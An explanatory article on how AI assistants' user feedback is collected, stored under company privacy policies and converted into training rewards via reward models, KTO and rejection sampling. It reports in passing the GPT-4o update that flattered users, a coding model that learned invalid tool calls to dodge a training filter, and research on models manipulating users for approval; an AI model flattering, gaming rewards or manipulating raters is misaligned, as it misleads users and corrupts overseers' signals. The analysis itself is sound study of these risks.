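# User feedback on AI assistants: its use for safety and improvement, and its limits

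## What is user feedback, and what do companies do with it?

User feedback on an AI assistant is any reaction by a user to the assistant's output. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside their answers. Pressing one is explicit feedback, because the user means it as a judgement. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company reads as a judgement, such as asking for a new answer or, for a programmer, keeping the code the assistant wrote. In-conversation feedback is praise, complaint or correction in the user's next message. Companies use all three kinds to train new models, decide which model to release and find faults.

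Users may come to like the answers more as a result. The assistant may also become more reliable, meaning that it gives more correct answers and does more tasks as the user asked. But users can like the answers more without the assistant becoming more reliable. For example, someone who cannot check an answer about tax law may well give a thumbs-up to a confident wrong one.

### Training and rewards

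A language model begins by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In its notice on model training, Anthropic compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete. Turning that into an assistant takes further training, which companies call post-training. OpenAI describes the steps in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which it published on 2 May 2025 after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The model first learns to imitate good responses written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring process gives each response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

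Over many prompts, the model moves towards whatever earns reward. Nothing in the procedure checks that the reward measures what the company intended, so the choice of reward matters a great deal. OpenAI combines several signals: whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published description of intended behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI concedes that "each one has its quirks". The weights given to these signals also shape the model. If the company gives more weight to what users like, correctness counts for relatively less, even if the correctness signal itself is unchanged.

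A program can check some of a model's answers during training, for instance in mathematics or coding. It can't check most conversation this way, and people cannot grade every response the model writes. So companies collect a sample of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They then use the reward model's scores in place of human judgements.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe such a system at Meta, which runs AI characters for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained their main reward model on paid annotators' choices between pairs of responses. They also trained user-signal models on live traffic, each predicting the chance of one user reaction, such as a thumbs-up. The annotators' judgements remained the main signal because the user data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. Nie and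 colleagues ended up relying on only two of the user-signal models, one for thumbs-up and one for whether the user carries on talking, and used them only to select training examples. They still consider how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning an open research question.

### Users and annotators

Annotators are people a company pays to judge outputs under written guidelines. The company decides what they see and what they look for. Meta's annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, then answer set questions, rank two responses or rewrite a poor one. Two of the questions never changed: whether the model had wrongly refused a request, and whether it had used a stock phrase. Nie and colleagues also screened the pairs of responses by differences in length and number of emojis, to keep the reward model from learning that answers are better when they are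 longer or have more emojis.

Companies don't have this sort of control over their users, who are unpaid and follow no guidelines. Two users may press the same button for unrelated reasons. But users know what they wanted, whereas annotators have to guess, which is hard work. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test language models, annotators compared answers to coding requests on seven dimensions while taking the part of a user unlike themselves. In interviews afterwards, they called the task "difficult" and "exhaustive", and several admitted to skimming the longest answers and relying on rules of thumb.

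*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) compares users' ratings of their conversations with outsiders' ratings. In the study, 39 crowd workers held 314 conversations with two language models and rated each one. Three outsiders also rated 96 of the conversations, under instructions to judge as if they were the user. Users tended to like a conversation more when they felt that the assistant's style resembled their own. The rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect match in order) was 0.75 in conversations about emotional experiences and 0.67 in conversations about encyclopaedic topics. The outsiders' ratings of the same resemblance were only weakly related to what users liked. One user, who had talked about the excitement of moving out west, rated the conversation 1 out of 5 for both preference and style, while the outsiders' average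 was 3.67 on both.

Some of that gap is noise in the outsiders' judgments, since they also agreed poorly with one another. A user's own impression should also matter most for style, so the result is not evidence that users can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether users' objections help models correct their answers. It took 1,000 examples from real conversations in which the user had objected to an answer, and asked models to improve the answer with and without seeing the objection. A large model addressed the complaint in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 89% when it could read it, while a small model did so in 26% and 53%. The users had therefore supplied something that the models often could not work out from the request alone. The exact percentages are somewhat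 uncertain because another model did the grading, and its verdicts on the real conversations matched human checks only loosely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

Feedback can also reflect one user's preferences rather than what everyone should get. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the objections, and it judged that only 47.9% would apply to any other user asking the same thing. They give the example of a person who asks for a pasta recipe and later complains that it should be vegan. An assistant could usefully remember that about this person, but it would be a mistake to train a model to give everyone vegan recipes because of it.

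### The kinds of feedback

Each kind of feedback can be interpreted in more than one way. The table lists the common kinds, the interpretation a company would hope for, and some ways that interpretation can be wrong.

| Kind of feedback | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The answer helped, or something went wrong | One press does not separate a correct answer from a pleasant one, and the user may be unable to check |
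| Emoji reaction, such as a heart | The answer pleased or moved the user | Warmth can earn a heart whatever the content; some people react out of politeness |
| Side-by-side choice between two answers | The user prefers one of them for this request | Both may be wrong; length or layout may decide; a hurried user may click either |
| Written report | The user describes a fault in their own words | Reports take effort, so they come from people with strong feelings; some are mistaken or malicious |
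| Praise or correction in the next message | The answer met the request or missed it | The user may have changed the request, or may be wrong |
| Regenerating an answer | The first answer disappointed | The user may like it and want a second version to compare |
| Keeping or undoing an edit | The work was good enough to use, or was not | People keep edits they have not read; they undo good ones when plans change |
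| Returning the next day | The assistant was worth coming back to | The problem may remain unsolved, or the user may return from habit or dependence |

Explicit reactions are clearer but scarce, since most answers receive no rating. Implicit ones arise in almost every session, but the company has to interpret them. At Meta, for example, Nie and colleagues counted a conversation as continuing if the user wrote again within ten minutes, and took this as a sign that the content was engaging and satisfactory. That is a fair guess for a character meant to entertain, but when an assistant is helping someone with a tax return, another message within ten minutes may just as well mean that the answer didn't help.

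Anyone who wants to use in-conversation feedback must first sort it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts a scheme with one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and explains how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. An ordinary follow-up question fits none of these categories, but in a chat log it can look much like a request for missing information.

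### Reward, release and alarm

A single thumbs-down can end up doing three jobs, and the demands on it differ from one to the next.

When companies use user feedback as a training reward, it becomes part of the score that reinforcement learning tries to increase. OpenAI did this in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considers the signal useful on the whole, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But training makes the model better at getting positive reactions, whatever causes them. If users slightly prefer agreeable answers, the model can learn to give them, even though such a small preference would hardly matter in a satisfaction survey.

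Companies also use feedback to choose which finished version of a model to release, without changing the model itself. They usually run an A/B test, in which they give randomly chosen users different versions and compare their behaviour. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance comes from the version and not from the sort of people using it. OpenAI runs A/B tests on a small number of users after its own evaluations and safety checks, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Meta's tests ran for seven days per model and measured engagement. Even with random assignment, a test shows only how the versions differ on what the company measures while the test runs. A week-long test of ratings and visits will miss harms that don't affect those measures or that take months to develop.

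Feedback can alert staff to a fault in a model that is already in use. After the April 2025 update reached all users, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, before it began to undo the change. The number of reports matters much less for this purpose. One detailed report can be enough if an engineer can reproduce the fault, whether or not the person who sent it resembles the average user. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because people do not report harms they have not noticed.

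### What a thumb sends to the company

A company can learn very little from a thumbs-up without also seeing the request and the answer. All three companies' policies let them keep much more than the rating itself.

When users give OpenAI or Anthropic a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they also submit the whole conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in August 2026, says the company may train on the entire ChatGPT conversation associated with the rating. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, an undated help page, says the company stores the entire conversation, including any custom styles or preferences. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat, and it removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback.

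Google may collect more than one conversation when a user submits feedback. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying answers, last updated on 26 October 2026, users can turn off Keep activity, a setting that lets Google use their chats to improve its AI. If a user who has turned it off then submits feedback, Google collects the feedback and the user's chats from the last 24 hours, including everything in them, such as uploaded files and data from connected apps. Specially trained staff review this material. Google refers to feedback in general, without specifically mentioning thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

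Sending feedback can override a user's decision to opt out of training. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, confirms that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does this for the conversation in question. (Training is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts.) ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, quotes a clause of Anthropic's privacy policy under which the company will use material for model improvement despite an opt-out if users have "explicitly reported the materials to us", for example through feedback mechanisms. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, noted the same exception when Anthropic announced new terms in August 2025. When Google's Keep activity setting is off, the company uses chats to improve its models only if the user sends feedback. People who have opted out thus still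 contribute training data, but mostly when they feel strongly enough to react.

Retention periods vary more. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, also undated, says the company keeps feedback for five years but removes an ordinary chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the five-year period comes from changes that took effect on 8 October 2025. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. OpenAI's US privacy policy of 18 May 2026 gives no separate period for feedback. OpenAI's general rule, repeated in its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, is to delete a chat within 30 days of the user's request, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons.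 A de-identified conversation already in a training set can therefore remain there after the user deletes the chat.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, but giving feedback can count as agreement. When a business user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Organisations that use OpenAI's programming interface can decide whether their members see a thumbs-down button in the testing area. Members who press it can choose to share the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files.

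A company can also ask for a rating without collecting the conversation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows users a short survey about how the session is going. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the survey records only the rating. Users may then get a separate request for permission to look at the transcript. Anthropic keeps transcripts shared this way for up to six months and says it won't train on them. The tool's feedback command, by contrast, sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years.

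## How is a rating turned into a change in the model?

A single thumbs-up has almost no effect on the model. Companies pool ratings from many conversations, turn each one into a training example, and use the examples to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. In the indirect method, a user-signal model predicts how users will react to an answer, and the company trains the assistant to write answers with good predicted reactions. A more direct method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains the assistant on the ratings themselves. Companies can also use the user-signal model's predictions just to pick training examples or to check a new model before release.

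Meta has published the most detailed account of the indirect route. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot using the heart emojis users left on its answers.

### From a log to a set of labels

The company first has to choose which reaction to use. Han and colleagues wanted one that was common enough to supply plenty of data, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they looked at which new users were still active in their second week. When the share of first-day answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active were 8% higher. For thumbs-up the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down 7% lower. Han and colleagues adjusted for some other differences, such as how many prompts people sent on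 the first day. These figures still don't show that earning hearts makes users stay, because people who enjoy chatting with an assistant may both give more hearts and come back more often.

Each logged example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's answer, and a record of whether the user had left a heart.

Nie and colleagues then filtered the data for their social chat characters, first removing material that failed privacy and safety checks. Next, they thinned out near-duplicates, using a model that converts each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. Finally, they capped each character's share of the conversations at 3% and required at least 10% of the samples to be first turns.

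Filters can fail or have unintended effects. Users rarely leave a heart when the assistant refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse, so a model trained on hearts gives justified refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples responsible, but this barely reduced the problem, so they kept the examples and relied on a separate safety reward instead. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, discarded examples in which its coding model had made an invalid tool call. This created a loophole, and the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail.

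Han and colleagues labelled an answer 1 if a user had given it a heart and 0 if not. Most of the zeros came from users who did nothing, and some of them may have liked the answer very much. Only about 0.1% of messages had hearts, so a model could be right about 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". The team therefore built a training set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts. This makes the predicted chance of a heart far too high, but it raises the odds for every answer by roughly the same factor, so the ranking of answers stays much the same.

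### Predicting the reaction

A language model normally ends in a layer that chooses the next word. To make a user-signal model, Han and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and replaced this layer with one that produces a single number. Call the conversation so far $x$, the answer $y$ and the number $u(x,y)$. The logistic function, written $\sigma$, converts the number into a probability $p$ that the user will react:

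$$p = \sigma(u(x,y)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(x,y)}}$$

Here $e$ is the constant, about 2.718. The probability is one half when $u$ is 0, close to 1 when $u$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when $u$ is large and negative.

Training then needs a measure of how wrong each prediction was. Han and colleagues, like Nie and colleagues, used the binary cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\big(s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big)$$

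The label $s$ is 1 if the user reacted and 0 otherwise, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms counts for each example, because either $s$ or $1-s$ is zero. If the model predicts a 90% chance of a heart, the loss is 0.11 when the user leaves one and 2.30 when they don't. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over all the examples, so confident mistakes have the most influence.

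This average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency. If 30% of users leave a heart on a certain kind of answer, the best prediction for it is 0.3. Whether the answer is true affects the score only to the extent that it affects how users react.

Han and colleagues tested their model on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it would score the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the team expected it to be useful only for improving tone or style.

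It can also be hard to tell which part of a conversation a user is reacting to. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. As a result, the researchers' thumbs models scored long answers above clarifying questions, even though the question may have made the good answer possible. The models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had sounded earlier in the conversation, rather than on the latest answer.

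### Why a lone thumb is not a comparison

Reward models trained on annotators' judgements usually work differently, because annotators choose between two answers to the same request. The standard formula for such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. Let $y_c$ be the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score for an answer. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers $y_c$ depends on the gap between the two scores:

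$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

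Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. This is useful because people may rate answers to some kinds of request more generously than others. Since both answers respond to the same request, any such effect cancels out.

A user who sees one answer and presses thumbs-up hasn't compared it with anything. The company doesn't know what that user would have thought of a different answer. It could pair the answer with one that got a thumbs-down in some other conversation, but then the requests would differ too. Someone who asked for a birthday poem may simply have been in a better mood than someone who asked about a tax penalty. (Side-by-side choices do supply proper pairs, but users make them only when the company shows them two answers.)

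Cross-entropy doesn't need pairs of answers, so it works with single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. But without pairs, the conversation's effect on the rating doesn't cancel out. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied a lot between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the answer.

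Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained without pairs, using a set of annotators' choices published by Anthropic. They trained one model on the original pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. For another, they randomly discarded one answer from each pair, labelled the remaining answer 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not, and trained with cross-entropy. The second model's accuracy at predicting annotators' choices was only 3% lower, and the gap shrank with more data.

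The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than learning from real user data. The team kept one answer from each pair at random, so every request was equally likely to end up with a 1 or a 0. A model could therefore gain nothing by recognising the kind of request, a shortcut that Nie and colleagues found in real user data.

### Combining approval with other rewards

Once it has a user-signal model, the company can score answers no user has ever seen, and it usually combines this score with others. In the simplest scheme, the total reward $R$ is a weighted sum:

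$$R = w_h h + w_s s + w_a a$$

Here $h$, $s$ and $a$ are an answer's scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted user approval ($s$ no longer stands for a label), and each $w$ is the weight the company gives the corresponding score. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 in all three.

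An example with invented scores shows the effect those weights can have. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer is blunt and accurate, and scores 0.80 for helpfulness, 0.90 for safety and 0.20 for approval. Another flatters the user and plays down the flaw, and scores 0.70, 0.90 and 0.90 on the same measures.

Without approval, the accurate answer gets 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.83, and the flattering one gets 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.76. Adding approval changes the totals as follows.

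| Weight on approval | Accurate answer | Flattering answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.76 | Accurate |
| 0.1 | 0.83 + 0.02 = 0.85 | 0.76 + 0.09 = 0.85 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 0.83 + 0.06 = 0.89 | 0.76 + 0.27 = 1.03 | Flattering |

The accurate answer scores higher on helpfulness in every row, and the weight on helpfulness never changes. The ranking flips because the two answers differ by 0.70 on approval and by 0.07 on everything else combined. They tie when the approval weight is 0.07 ÷ 0.70, or 0.1. A small weight on approval can therefore decide the ranking when answers differ much more on approval than on the other scores.

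A weight of 0.1 doesn't have the same effect in every system, because scores come on different scales. In Han and colleagues' evaluation, the version trained without hearts averaged 1.53 for helpfulness but only 0.022 for predicted hearts. A company has to account for these differences before it can interpret its weights.

The example also simplifies what Meta did. Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own prompts rather than adding up three scores for each answer. They used instruction and reasoning tasks for helpfulness, deliberately provocative requests for safety, and ordinary user prompts for hearts. But all three rewards changed the parameters of the same model, so what it learned from one set of prompts could affect its answers to another.

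Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, as a possible alternative to simple mixing. With a minimum helpfulness score of 0.75 in the business-plan example, the flattering answer would fail however much users liked it. This would work only as well as the helpfulness model, which would have to give the answer a low score for skipping over the flaw.

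### Keeping the new model near the old one

If training did nothing but raise the reward, the model could drift into writing strange text that happens to score well. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the example of a model that loses its grammar. Reward models are also less trustworthy on answers unlike any in their training data. So developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model. Training then tries to maximise

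$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The average covers many prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the model writes to them, and $r(x,y)$ is now the total reward. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, which is usually the assistant as it was before this stage. $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two models behave:

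$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \text{average of } \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the new model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the old model's probability of doing so. If the two models are identical, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. The penalty grows as the new model puts more probability on answers the old one would rarely write.

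*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact solution to this problem. In the ideal new model, the probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

In the business-plan example, with a weight of 0.3 on approval, the flattering answer has a reward of 1.03 and the other answer 0.89. Suppose the old model wrote each answer half the time. With a strong penalty ($\beta = 1$), the ideal new model gives the flattering answer 53% of the time. With a weak one ($\beta = 0.1$), it does so 80% of the time. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but the reward still determines the direction. The penalty also does little to prevent faults the old model already had. If the old model often flattered people, the new one can do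 so more often with little penalty.

### Training on the thumbs themselves

A company can also train the assistant directly on feedback, without a user-signal model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, does this but needs people's choices between pairs of answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO for data in which each answer is labeled good or bad.

KTO is based on an idea from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under uncertainty. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each extra bit of gain or loss matters less the further the outcome already is from that point. They also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. KTO treats each answer as a gain or loss in a similar way.

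The method starts with how much more likely the answer has become during training:

$$r_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

This is positive if the new model is more likely than the old one to write the answer, and negative if it is less likely. KTO compares it with a reference point $z_0$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. It then assigns the answer a value $v$:

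$$v = \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) \quad \text{if the label is good}$$

$$v = \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) \quad \text{if the label is bad}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and both are 1 by default. $\beta$ controls how quickly the value $v$ levels off. The loss is the average of $\lambda - v$ over all the examples, where $\lambda$ is $\lambda_D$ for a desirable example and $\lambda_U$ for an undesirable one. Training reduces the loss by making desirable answers more likely and undesirable answers less likely, relative to the reference point.

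For instance, let $\beta$ be 0.1, $z_0$ be 5 and $r_\theta$ be 15. If a user gives the answer a thumbs-up, the answer's value is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, and the loss is 0.27. If the user gives it a thumbs-down, the value is 0.27 and the loss is 0.73, so there is more loss for training to reduce, which it does by making the answer less likely.

The reference point, $z_0$, discourages crude changes that would otherwise reduce the loss on good answers while also affecting the model's other answers. Such changes raise $z_0$ too, so they achieve little. Calculating $z_0$ exactly would take too long, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by deliberately mismatching a small batch of examples, pairing the first prompt with the second answer and so on, and checking how much likelier the mismatched answers have become.

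Users rarely give equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the weights can correct for this. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight on good examples be between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight on bad ones. If users gave ten times as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down, a company could leave $\lambda_D$, the weight on each good example, at 1 and set $\lambda_U$, the weight on each bad one, between about 6.7 and 10. When avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones, as with toxic language, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad examples more total weight.

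KTO did well in its developers' tests. In one, they trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on a public set of conversations, using only one answer to each prompt. This cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the resulting model's answers to a set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs. The margin of error was nearly four percentage points, so KTO probably did about as well as DPO with far less data. But the labels came from a curated research dataset, not from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a live product.

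Real thumbs ratings contain more mistakes, and KTO can reduce their effect on training. The logistic function is almost flat at its ends, so an example has little effect once its $r_\theta$ is far from the reference point. KTO will therefore largely ignore an accidental thumbs-up on a terrible answer, but it may also ignore a correct rating of an unusual answer that would be very useful for training.

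Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for using the same reference point for every prompt in a batch. Their own method, Direct Reward Optimisation, trains a second model to estimate a baseline $V(x)$ for each prompt, roughly the reward an answer to that prompt can be expected to get. A thumbs-up then counts for less on a request where nearly every answer gets one. If the baseline is accurate, this adjusts for requests that tend to get high or low ratings whatever the answer. The method clearly outperformed KTO in their experiments, but these used T5 models with at most 3 billion parameters, which are older and much smaller than the models behind current assistants.

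Companies can repeat any of these methods as new ratings arrive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model with KTO on feedback from simulated users, to see whether it would learn to manipulate people into giving a thumbs-up (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

### Picking the best of several answers

Rejection sampling is a gentler way to use a reward model. As Lambert describes it, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, often 10 to 30. The reward model scores them, and the developers train the current model to imitate the best ones, much as they would train it on good answers written by people. A related technique, best-of-N sampling, also generates several answers and picks the highest-scoring one, but shows it to the user without changing the model.

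Developers have to decide whether "best" means best for each prompt or best overall. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the top answer to each prompt gives five answers with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five highest scores overall gives two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The second method may throw away useful training material, because Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so a low score may reflect the prompt more than the answer. Nie and colleagues found, for instance, that long conversations got systematically lower scores.

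Nie and colleagues used rejection sampling, keeping the top-scoring answer to each prompt only if it reached a minimum score. They rebuilt the training set from recent conversations for each new model. Their thumbs-up model supplied only an extra score for ranking the candidate answers, because they thought it too easy to exploit as a direct reward. Rejection sampling limits the risk of exploitation, since existing models write all the candidates and staff can check the chosen answers for odd patterns before training. Nie and colleagues checked by comparing accepted and rejected answers for differences in features such as length, formatting and emojis.

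Lambert also suggests testing whether the reward model helps by training a second copy of the language model on randomly picked answers and comparing it with the copy trained on high-scoring answers. If the second copy does at least as well, the scores aren't helping.

Rejection sampling can change a model substantially if developers repeat it often enough, because a preference that slightly affects each selection can have a large effect after thousands of them. Han and colleagues' reinforcement learning was a repeated form of rejection sampling. At each of around 10,000 steps, their model wrote four answers to a prompt, and the system selected the best and updated the model towards it, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

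### Testing and release

The user-signal model can also test finished models. Han and colleagues had ten candidate models answer the same 10,000 prompts and calculated each one's average predicted chance of a heart. They then compared these averages with A/B test results and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Meta could therefore estimate, before any users saw a new model, whether they would give it more or fewer hearts, and hold back a model that looked worse.

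None of those ten models was trained directly to earn hearts, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. Once a company trains a model to raise a score, a high score may only mean that the model gives answers the scorer overrates. Han and colleagues also warn that slower outcomes, such as whether users stay, are much harder to predict. They recommend using the score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

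To guard against overrated answers, Nie and colleagues used two differently built reward models to compare each new version with the old one on prompts kept out of training. OpenAI said in May 2025 that before an A/B test, it tests the model on mathematics, coding and chat, has experienced staff try it, and runs safety tests that can block a release.

At Meta, Nie and colleagues typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and another 10% to the current one, then compared the results. The company released eight new versions of its social chat model this way between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. Jackson and colleagues report a much faster cycle for a coding model, with about five hours between collecting user reactions and releasing an update.

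## Who gives feedback, and what can their ratings not show?

Very few answers get a rating. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google built for its own programmers. They examined nine weeks of use in spring 2025 by a random sample of 372 people who had each made more than ten requests. These programmers could rate any answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they gave only about 200 ratings in about 6,300 conversations. They rated 0.6% of turns, and 2% of conversations included a rating. Hearts on Meta's chatbot were even rarer, at about 0.1% of messages.

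The rate rises when researchers also count what users write. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the tone of each message that followed an answer, and it labelled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. On a sample that two people also labelled, the model agreed with them 75% of the time. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger count from WildFeedback, a dataset built by software that searches ChatGPT conversations for written feedback. The software found feedback in 38,992 of 1.02 million conversations, just under 4%.

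By contrast, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages its researchers read in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They used a broad definition that includes rephrasing a request or asking for a missing detail. When they had GPT-4o-mini label the same conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback they had marked. A published feedback rate therefore means little without the definition and method behind it.

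Written feedback also leans towards complaints, because a satisfied user has no need to write again. In Google's data, conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. A third of conversations ended after a single request, so there was no later message to analyse. Other behaviour, such as copying an answer, is just as hard to interpret. According to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it.

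### Who rates, and why others don't

Companies publish little about which users rate responses. The best public evidence is a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, reported in *Constraining Participation* (2024). Three quarters of them had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point, but this is weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general because the researchers advertised on forums for AI enthusiasts and asked paid recruits about their feedback habits before inviting them.

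Comparisons within the sample are more useful. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak (0.17 and 0.15, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe their own use of the product or report a technical fault. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. A company that relies on comments may therefore learn more about technical faults than about biased answers.

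Among the 78 respondents who hadn't given feedback, the most common reason, at 35%, was not knowing that they could. Sharma and colleagues heard the same from four of the five inexperienced users they interviewed. Their 11 experienced users had other reasons. Many found it quicker to repeat the request, start a new chat, try another assistant or fix the answer themselves. Several knew that something was wrong but couldn't explain what. One abandoned a task if the assistant hadn't managed it within 15 to 20 minutes. The company may never get a rating for failures like these, even though the user was very dissatisfied.

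In a second study, Sharma and colleagues gave 20 people two tasks, one with ChatGPT's ordinary interface and one with a version that helped them express feedback. People gave more feedback, and of higher quality, with the second version. But more feedback from the same sort of people would still leave out other users.

The mix of people who rate can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to classify over 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It looked for conversations that might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values. These became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Claude or its users may have changed. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have given ratings to complain about them,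 so other kinds of conversation made up a larger share of those rated. The researchers could not separate these explanations. A company has the same difficulty when it compares this year's ratings with last year's.

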